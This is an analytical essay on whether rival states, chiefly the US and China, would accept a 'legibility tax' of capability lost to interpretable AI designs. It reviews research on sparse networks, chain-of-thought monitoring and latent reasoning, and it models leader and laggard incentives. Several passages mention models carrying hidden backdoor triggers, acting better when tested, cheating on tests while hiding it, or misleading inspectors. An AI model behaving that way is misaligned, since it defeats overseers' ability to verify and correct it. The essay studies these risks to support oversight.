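# Leader and laggard incentives when rival states negotiate an AI legibility tax

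## What a legibility agreement between rival states would require

A legibility agreement is a hypothetical kind of arms control for artificial intelligence. Two rival states would each promise to build only AI systems that the other side's inspectors can understand, and to let those inspectors examine them. The logic comes from nuclear arms control, where a state that can see what its rival has does not have to plan for the worst. But while counting missiles does not reduce their range, requiring AI systems to be understandable may well make them less capable, or more expensive to build at the same capability. Much of the doubt about whether two rivals would sign comes from these drawbacks.

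No treaty of this kind exists. The states that matter most at present are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems.

### Why inspectors cannot read an ordinary neural network

The leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input (a question, a photograph, a page of code) to produce an output. Developers start with random weights and run a training program that adjusts them a little at a time to improve the output. The finished network may write software or find security flaws in a bank's systems, yet its developers have no list of the rules it follows. An inspector can ask for the source code of ordinary software, but the nearest equivalent for a neural network is its list of weights.

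Having that list tells a state little about how the model would behave. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, as the pseudonymous writer scaling01 recounts in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Kimi-K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone may download it. An American agency can study a complete copy for as long as it likes, but it cannot tell from the copy what the model would do in a situation nobody has tried.

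The agency can run tests, which catch many problems but cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase or date, and an examiner who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

If China deploys an opaque AI system in its armed forces, the United States cannot tell whether the system respects limits that China has promised to observe. It also cannot tell whether the system is under China's control, and Chinese engineers may be unable to reassure anyone that it is, because the system is opaque to them too.

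### What the rule would ask for

Under a legibility requirement, each side must build AI systems whose workings or reasoning the rival's inspectors can understand. At least three kinds of design could meet this requirement.

One requirement would be that developers keep a model's multi-step reasoning in readable text. Many current models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer, and inspectors can read it for plans or motives that the answer alone would not reveal. The rule would forbid opaque reasoning (also called neuralese or latent reasoning), in which a model carries its intermediate steps forward as strings of internal numbers. These can hold far more information per step than a word can, so a developer who gives them up may lose performance. Even readable text is imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation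 that produced the answer.

Sparse networks can make the computation itself easier to trace. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a researcher who tries to trace one behaviour ends up tracing nearly everything. In a sparse network, most connections are set to zero, and the few that remain can form small circuits that a person can follow from input to output. However, today's chips are fastest on dense blocks of numbers, so sparse networks tend to use them inefficiently.

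The remaining option is to build a system from separable modules, each with a known job or body of knowledge, joined by links that inspectors can watch. For example, if one module held all the system's knowledge of virology, an inspector could check that a given copy lacks that module. The drawback is that the modules can share less of what they learn.

In one more ambitious proposal, by Tegmark and Omohundro, researchers would use interpretability techniques to extract an algorithm from a network's weights and then prove mathematically that the algorithm meets stated safety requirements. Finke (2026), who describes the scheme in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says only that such proofs could conceivably rule out harmful output.

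A legibility requirement differs from the better-known idea of capping AI development. Finke's own analysis, like the proposal by Scher and colleagues on which it builds, assumes a limit on the computing power a state may use to train a model. Inspectors can enforce such a cap by monitoring chips and power supplies, without examining what the chips produce. A legibility requirement would regulate the models themselves without limiting computing power. Compliance would be harder to check, and each side would learn much more about what the other has made.

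### The legibility tax and the puzzle it poses

The legibility tax, *k*, is the ratio of the compute (computing power) a legible system needs to the compute an opaque one needs to reach the same capability. If *k* = 3, a model that 10,000 chips could train in three months as an opaque system would take 30,000 chips to train in the same time as a legible one. The value of *k* depends on the design and is uncertain for the most capable systems.

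The leader is the state with the more capable AI systems, and the laggard is the state behind it. The lead is the number of months since the leader first reached the laggard's current capability. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a state with ten times its rival's computing power but algorithms half as efficient has five times its rival's effective compute. Cheating means secretly building or using an opaque system while the other side complies.

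Suppose the leader has 12 units of effective compute, the laggard has 4, and *k* = 2. If both comply, their systems perform like opaque systems built with 6 and 2 units. The leader still has three times as much as the laggard, so in this example a tax that falls equally on both does not change who is ahead or by what ratio. If both care about safety, the tax looks like a small sacrifice.

A legibility tax that both states bear leaves the leader's threefold advantage unchanged, but a secret exemption would change it. If the laggard cheats, it keeps its 4 units against the leader's 6, and the leader's advantage shrinks to one and a half times. If the leader cheats, it keeps 12 units against the laggard's 2, and its advantage grows to sixfold. Either state can therefore gain on its rival by evading the tax undetected, without buying a chip or inventing anything. Even when both states bear the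 tax, it appears harmless only under certain assumptions, chiefly that *k* is the same for both and that the ratio between them is what they care about.

### How far ahead the United States is

Finke writes that signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. In a July 2026 paper, Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead, citing Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

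Seven months is thus an average over several years, not an estimate for December 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have lagged the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, by four months on average. This is only indirect evidence of the gap between China and America, because it compares open models with closed ones, but Chinese companies do make some of the strongest open-weight models.

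The measured gap between open and closed models varies by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Developers' own results call for the same caution. scaling01 reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A reader could infer parity or a clear American lead, depending on which Claude model they use for comparison.

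A lead in months is also different from a ratio of effective compute, and one can be small while the other is large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If spending alone determined the gap, one might expect those companies to be more than a few months behind. They may be closer partly because laggards learn from what leaders have already done, for instance by training on a stronger model's outputs.

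A lead of four to ten months seems a fair estimate. That is a wide range for a negotiator, because an American official who believes the lead is ten months and a Chinese official who believes it is four would disagree about what each side was risking before discussing any terms.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September 2026, He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said that the two sides had discussed AI within their trade talks for the first time (Qin 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). By 26 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments had announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

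The American and Chinese announcements of the dialogue gave few details. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026". In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership,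 which is a leading state's concern.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the month's US-China dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, alongside the alert channel (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that there was no commitment to slow development. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

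Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction at the time over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. According to the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain the technology, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

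The most definite result came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reports something broader in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account and deserves little weight until one of the governments uses it. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place or whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

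Neither government has proposed a legibility requirement. The closest item on the agenda is the exchange of testing methods, but a state can explain how it tests its models without letting a rival examine one, so the rival has to take the explanation on trust. The promise about military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI and would apply equally to legible and opaque systems. The other side has to take that promise on trust too.

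Researchers outside government have started working on how to replace that trust with evidence. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues. They examine how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims that can be checked, and they discuss three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing.

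A legibility requirement would need the same translation, which would yield at least three claims: that the declared model reasons in text or has the sparse or modular structure the agreement requires, that the model the inspectors examined is the one in use, and that the state is running no undeclared model. Legible design helps a great deal with the first claim, but it does nothing to show that the state isn't running an opaque system in a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

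## How much performance legible designs give up

Published comparisons of legible and opaque systems use models far smaller than frontier models, and their estimates of *k* range from about 1 to about 1,000.

That spread reflects both real differences between designs and researchers' choices about what to count. A developer pays for training once but pays for running the model every time it answers, and a design can be cheap to train but expensive to run, or the reverse. Equal capability is also hard to define, because two models that predict text equally well may not be equally good at mathematics.

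### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to zero. Training started with all the weights in use. After each small adjustment, the training program kept only the largest weights in each block and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

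To test whether the sparse models were easier to read, the team wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as much of the network as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining parts are the task's circuit, and the team measured its size by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to draw them all.

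With a circuit that small, a researcher can predict a model's mistakes before seeing them. One model tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model miscount, and it did. Long lists also caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An arms inspector would want this kind of knowledge, but getting it was slow. The team studied three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked those tasks because they looked simple.

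The team estimates a compute penalty of 100 to 1,000 times for both training and running. Much of this penalty comes from the design of the chips. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. A sparse network's remaining weights are scattered, so a developer must either give the fast units blocks made almost entirely of zeros or do the useful arithmetic on the slow ones. Training wastes more compute because the program has to calculate an adjustment for every weight before it can tell which ones to keep.

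Gao and colleagues see considerable room to make their sparse models more efficient. For instance, many units in the models do nothing, and better software could skip some of the zeros. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would lag behind a dense chip, because the wiring to connect any weight to any unit takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. Even if engineers cut the lower of the two estimates tenfold, *k* would still be 10.

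Models that incur this penalty are still only partly legible. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) zeroed one surviving weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, which counted only if it held up on new text. By this test, about 15% of the surviving weights in one of Gao's models had a reliable explanation, compared with about 10% in another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The test is strict, because a weight with two intelligible jobs may fail it. Still, a state that accepted a hundredfold penalty could not give an inspector a short explanation of most of its model's surviving weights.

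A less drastic design keeps the weights dense and makes the signals sparse. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, the ParityTransformer. Each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers (2,048 in the paper's larger model) and seems to fit many more concepts than that into the list by letting them overlap. The ParityTransformer therefore puts a gate in each layer. The gate has a very large fixed catalogue of possible features, but only a few can be active at once, and the block of units behind the gate receives only those. An inspector who reads the active features therefore knows everything that reached that block. Storing the whole catalogue would take too much memory, so the chip recomputes each entry from its catalogue number when needed.

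This design slows training far less. A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights needed 20 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one) to predict text about as well as an ordinary model of the same size did after 3 billion, a ratio of 6.7. It also took about 1.2 times as long to process each token, so training took roughly 8 times as long overall. Mack and colleagues put the full range at 8 to 14 times.

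That range may be too low. It comes from comparing models of the same size, and a developer free to choose any size of ordinary model could probably have reached the same score with less compute. The gate also doesn't cover attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words, because gating it made the features harder to interpret. The models compared had 1.3 billion weights, about two thousand times fewer than Kimi-K3.

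Training an ordinary model first and making it sparse afterwards may sacrifice even less performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention alone and aims to preserve performance. However, the sparse model works somewhat differently from the original. On two test tasks in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the paper reports that the most important attention units before and after the change overlapped by only 40 to 50%. An inspector who studies the sparse version would not necessarily learn how the original works, so the agreement would have to require the state to use the sparse version instead of the original.

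### Keeping the reasoning in text

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model gets around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as part of its input. Developers adopted these chains of thought because they help models solve harder problems, not to please inspectors.

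According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 without written reasoning correctly answers half of questions that take a person about three minutes. The question length at which frontier models reach that score has doubled roughly every year since 2019. On longer problems, models need to record their intermediate steps, which for now they do mostly in text.

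Text can carry much less information than a model's internal numbers, though. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys less than 16 bits per token, while a list of 2,048 internal numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 33,000 bits. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a model could use.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call what developers give up to keep reasoning readable the monitorability tax, and they argue that companies may need to coordinate if it turns out to be large. They asked an informal sample of technically minded AI safety people how large it would be. The median answer was that opaque reasoning would be 10 times more efficient at the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), but answers varied enormously. This is the only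 direct estimate of *k* for the systems that matter most for a treaty, and it is based on guesses made before the experiments of 2026.

The results of those experiments are mixed. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, adapted a language model with 3 billion weights to reason without writing out its steps. Their system, LOTUS, places a block of blank positions between the question and the answer, then runs the whole network over all of them several times, refining the internal numbers at each pass. On school mathematics problems, it scored within one percentage point of the same model reasoning in text. This improved on earlier methods of opaque reasoning, which had fallen further and further behind text once models passed a billion weights.

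LOTUS also finished its reasoning 2.5 to 6.9 times sooner, though it probably does more arithmetic in total, because it gives roughly one position to every token that the written version would contain and processes each position several times. It is faster because it processes many positions at once, which chips do much better than processing them one after another. A state that wanted quick reactions, in cyber defence for example, might value the speed more than the compute.

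LOTUS is also partly legible. Fan and colleagues trained each blank position to match the corresponding word of a written solution, and when they converted the finished positions back into words, they recovered most of the expected steps. That is encouraging for an inspector, but the system produces its answer from the internal numbers, not from the recovered words. The match might not survive if a developer trained the system further for performance alone.

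LOTUS is a looped model, meaning that it runs the same layers several times. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to measure how much looping helps when total compute is fixed. It helped less than spending the same compute on a larger ordinary model. A model with 410 million weights that looped four times predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. By that measure *k* is about 0.6, so a state would save compute by giving up loops.

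However, loops are meant to improve reasoning, and Schwethelm and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models did worse than non-looped models on prediction and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on tests of reasoning. The technique is also improving. They measure the value of a loop with an exponent, where 0 means that repeating a layer adds nothing and 1 means that it is as good as adding a new layer. Their basic design scored 0.46, which rose to 0.65 when they gave the model extra paths for carrying information from one pass to the next.

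A developer can also combine loops with written reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes a programming model that loops twice. A version that also wrote out its reasoning scored 26.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains from looping and writing. This complicates a legibility requirement, because a model can produce pages of readable reasoning while doing a growing share of the work in loops that the text doesn't show.

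Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used looping, also called recurrent depth, in part of its Astra model to make it more efficient. A second-hand account by Trade The News adds that OpenAI deliberately limited the looping to keep the chain of thought legible. If that is true, OpenAI had already accepted some legibility tax without a treaty. The size of that tax is unknown. The same account notes that nobody has shown that looping caused Astra's gains, and to test this, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop.

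### Making the text informative

A chain of thought in plain English can still leave out what an inspector needs. Developers have a reason to train models to write shorter ones, since every token costs money, and that training may remove the revealing steps.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more compute each time it runs, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax, but it may take less compute to train because of its size. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise finds that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

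Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair reasoning that had become too terse. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. An AI judge scored how complete and understandable its reasoning was, and on a set of hard science questions the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then had the model write several chains of thought for each question, and rewarded a chain when it made the answer that followed more predictable than the other chains did. They also penalised the model for changing what a given chain leads to, so that it could not easily earn more reward by inventing a private code.

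On the science questions, this repair recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the token saving. To illustrate what that might mean for *k*, suppose the original model used 1,000 tokens and the terse one 500. The repaired model would then use about 600, or 1.2 times as many as the terse model. That is a small tax, but it restores only about half of the lost score. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the method recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving. Either harder reasoning is more difficult to repair, or the method works best on science questions, the kind used in training.

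Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on a model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37% afterwards, with few false alarms. The monitor still missed most of the cheating even though the researchers were trying to expose it, and a state with something to hide would not run the repair.

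The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", because monitoring works only if the text reflects what the model goes on to do. Anwar's method partly accounts for this by rewarding text that predicts the answer, whether or not it pleases a reader.

The term "legibility tax" comes from research on answers that a weaker system can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to train one model, the prover, to solve mathematics problems and explain its solutions, while a weaker model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was right. The prover sometimes had to argue for a wrong answer, which made the verifier better at detecting wrong solutions. The explanations became easier to check, but the prover got only 60% of its answers right,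 compared with 80% for a model trained for correctness alone.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, largely removed this loss by dividing the work. They trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a translator to turn the solver's work into a form that the verifier could check. The solver scored 57.0% on their test alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a prover trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because the prover could not think in text before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

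The bigger difficulty for an arms inspector is that the translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee count a translator as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the steps in between are entirely different. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's soundness doesn't depend on how the solver found it. But an inspector looking at a military planning system wants to know why it chose one plan over another, and a translator trained to be convincing might supply a good argument that had nothing to do with the choice. The method therefore nearly eliminates the legibility tax when inspectors only need to check answers, but not when they need to know how the system made its choice.

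### Separable modules

Kim and Lee's solver and translator also form a simple modular system, with two parts that have known jobs and pass text between them. Splitting the work barely reduced accuracy, though the developer has to train and run a second model. It would be rash to assume that confining a model's knowledge of virology to one module would reduce performance as little.

Splitting a network into parts doesn't have to waste compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, while the rest stay idle. Mack and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Krajewski and others that the efficiency advantage of these models over dense ones keeps widening as they grow. But the division of work among the experts emerges during training and seldom matches any job an inspector could name.

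Giving each expert a nameable job would reduce the savings. A chip has to load an expert's weights from memory before using them, which is efficient only if many tokens need that expert at the same moment. Developers therefore usually push the router to spread the work evenly, but a virology module would be idle most of the time. Each module would also have to learn some things, such as grammar or arithmetic, that a single network learns once. Both effects suggest that *k* is above 1, but a developer would have to train a system with assigned modules and an ordinary one to the same capability to measure how far above.

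### Why the tax at the frontier is unknown

The tax on readable reasoning depends on a rival design that may not exist yet. While the best available models reason in text, *k* is about 1, because a state that renounces opaque reasoning gives up nothing anyone knows how to build. If a company then finds an opaque design that needs a fifth of the compute, *k* jumps to 5, even though legible systems are no worse than before. Sparse networks, by contrast, are a new legible design whose opaque rival is the ordinary dense network, which engineers have been improving for many years, so research on sparse networks could bring *k* down.

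Negotiators can't be sure what opaque reasoning is worth unless someone builds a strong system that uses it, which the agreement would forbid. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would help a little. Under it, companies would regularly report how their designs affect monitoring, including how much reasoning a model could do out of sight, and explain how they trade performance against readability. These reports would cover designs that companies have already tried, but they would still be better evidence than a poll.

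One reason to think that *k* would rise as systems become more capable comes from theory. Fan and colleagues cite a proof about working out whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. A model using opaque steps can answer in a number of steps proportional to the size of the map, while written reasoning would need a number proportional to its square. If the map is ten times larger, the model needs ten times as many opaque steps or a hundred times as many written ones, so the penalty for writing grows tenfold. Few real tasks are this tidy, and a step is not a fixed amount of compute, but a penalty that grows with the difficulty of the problem would be largest for the systems that matter most, those capable enough to work on the hardest problems.

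Some experimental evidence also supports this. *Parcae* (2026) reports that for a model with a fixed number of weights, the best number of loops grows roughly as the training budget to the power 0.4. A budget 100 times larger would then call for about six times as many loops, so a ban on looping would sacrifice more performance as budgets grew. However, developers with larger budgets also build larger models, which may weaken the effect.

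The legibility tax on sparse networks could rise for a different reason. Gao and colleagues struggled to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they warn that more capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply. If so, a state that had to keep its systems as readable as before would need more resources for each gain in capability.

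Not all the evidence shows the legibility tax rising with model size. The ParityTransformer's overhead in training text fell from 9.4 times at 205 million weights to 6.7 times at 1.3 billion. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a rising tax is not inevitable.

Better tools for reading ordinary models could make much of this unnecessary. If inspectors could understand a dense, opaque network directly, no state would have to build anything else, and *k* would be close to 1. Gao and colleagues took a step toward this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between them at every layer. When they altered a readable part of the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model's behaviour shifted in the expected direction. They suggest applying the method only to a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far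 fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into a longer list of features. Researchers have extracted up to 34 million features from one of Anthropic's Claude models. But Mack and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, score almost as well on some measures of interpretability as those trained on real models. A plausible-looking feature may therefore reflect the text more than the model. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what models can do, and that the gap may widen as models grow.

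Other tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and Barez and colleagues review several of them. An inspector could read the translation much like a chain of thought. But a rival state would need the tool to be very reliable, because the developer might have trained the model to mislead inspectors. For the next few years, then, it seems safer to plan for a tax than to count on these tools to remove it.

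Each value of *k* in the table compares a legible design with an ordinary or opaque alternative. The values come from different tests on models of different sizes, so they are only a rough guide to the frontier.

| Legible design | Evidence | Rough *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Gao and colleagues: small models trained on Python code | 100 to 1,000, for training and running |
| Sparse signals between layers | Mack and colleagues: models with up to 1.3 billion weights | 8 to 14, for training |
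| Reasoning in text, without loops or other opaque reasoning | Schwethelm and colleagues: equal prediction of text; Fan and colleagues: near-equal accuracy in mathematics; poll by Delaney and colleagues | About 1 or less on present evidence; median guess of 10 for artificial general intelligence |
| Reasoning trained to be more informative | Anwar and colleagues: about half of the lost readability recovered | Perhaps 1.2, for running only |
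| Answers rewritten so that others can check them | Kim and Lee: almost no loss of accuracy in school mathematics | Near 1, plus the cost of the translator |
| Modules with assigned jobs | Indirect: mixture-of-experts models save compute, but their experts have no assigned jobs | Unclear, probably above 1 |

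## When an equal tax leaves the ranking unchanged

A tax that falls equally on both states leaves the leader ahead, so a supporter of a legibility agreement could argue that the size of *k* hardly matters if each state mainly wants to be stronger than the other.

Any tax that applies equally to all the states leaves their ranking unchanged, but it may shrink the leader's margin, and a state that is ahead cares about how far ahead it is. Whether the margin shrinks depends on how an advantage in AI turns into an advantage in power, which nobody has measured.

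### What the tax costs in time

A state that pays a legibility tax doesn't lose the missing capability for good. Its effective compute keeps growing, so it reaches the same capability later. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate *g*, then after *t* years it is e^(*gt*) times as large as at the start. A legible system matches today's opaque one once this growth has made up for the factor *k*, so

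delay = ln *k* / *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

When effective compute grows tenfold a year, *g* is ln 10, or about 2.3. A tax of 3 then causes a delay of 1.1 / 2.3 years, or about 5.7 months, and a tax of 10 causes a delay of 12 months. Each further factor of ten adds another year. By this formula, the penalty of 8 to 14 times for networks with sparse signals means a delay of 11 to 14 months, and the penalty of 100 to 1,000 times for sparse weights means two to three years. Reasoning trained to be more informative, at perhaps 1.2 times, would add less than a month.

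The delay stays constant as long as *k* and *g* do, so a state that starts 5.7 months behind where it could have been is still 5.7 months behind years later.

Tenfold growth is a round number near the low end of current estimates. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, 2.5 times as much investment in hardware, and algorithms that need a third of the compute for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and call conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold, which together would mean 10 to 30 times.

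Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a lower figure for algorithmic improvement, 2.1 times a year. Most of the gains it found depended on scale, so a better algorithm might save a great deal of compute in a huge training run and almost none in a small one. Much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms may therefore result from larger budgets. With training compute growing 4.1 times a year, an algorithmic improvement of 2.1 times would give total growth of about 8.6 times a year.

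The table shows how much these differences matter. Its last column gives the leader's effective compute as a multiple of the laggard's for a seven-month lead.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Delay if *k* = 3 | Delay if *k* = 10 | Lead ratio for a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 times | 6.1 months | 12.8 months | 3.5 |
| 10 times | 5.7 months | 12 months | 3.8 |
| 30 times | 3.9 months | 8.1 months | 7.3 |

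### How a lead in months becomes a ratio

If capability depends only on effective compute, a leader seven months ahead had as much effective compute seven months ago as the laggard has now. At tenfold growth a year, the leader's effective compute has since grown by a factor of 10^(7/12), or about 3.8. This factor is the lead ratio, *R*, the leader's effective compute divided by the laggard's. In general, *R* = e^(*g* × lead), with the lead in years.

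*R* is sensitive to the length of the lead. Epoch AI's shortest gap since 2023, four months, gives an *R* of 2.2, and its longest, fourteen months, gives 14.7. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and other pressures might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month gap would put *R* at 5.6.

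A common tax leaves both *R* and the lead in months unchanged. Suppose that with opaque systems the United States would reach some capability in January 2028 and China would reach it that August. With *k* = 10, the dates become January and August 2029. The United States gets the capability a year later, but still seven months before China.

These results assume that *g* stays constant, and it may not once AI systems do much of the research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival that stayed six months behind throughout would trail by about 6% of the capability scale at the beginning and by more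 than half of it at the end. A common delay would therefore hurt the leader even if its lead in months didn't change, because it would postpone the stage at which a lead of a few months becomes a very large gap in capability.

### Two formulas for who prevails

Economists model rivalry with a contest function, a formula that converts what each side brings to a struggle into its probability of winning or its share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these formulas with wars, lawsuits and election campaigns in mind.

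In the ratio form, the leader's chance is *L* / (*L* + *F*), where *L* is the leader's effective compute and *F* the laggard's. With *L* = 3.83 and *F* = 1, that is 79%. A tax of 10 divides both quantities by 10, to 0.383 and 0.1, and the chance is still 79%. Hirshleifer raises both quantities to a power, which sets how strongly the contest favours the larger side. Squaring them gives the leader 94% and taking square roots gives it 66%, but the tax cancels out whatever the power.

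In the difference form, the leader's chance depends on how many units it is ahead:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*L* − *F*)))

With the same starting numbers, the leader is 2.83 units ahead and has a 94% chance. A tax of 10 cuts its lead to 0.283 units and its chance to 57%. The laggard's chance rises from 6% to 43%, though the leader still has 3.8 times as much effective compute. If this formula describes the rivalry between the United States and China, an agreement that taxes both equally transfers a lot of power to China.

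The percentages depend on the unit used to measure effective compute, though a common tax brings the contest closer to even in any unit. If effective compute were measured in units a tenth as large, the leader would be almost certain to win without the tax and would have a 94% chance with it. Hirshleifer's formula multiplies the difference in effective compute by a parameter that would settle the choice of unit, but nobody has estimated that parameter for AI.

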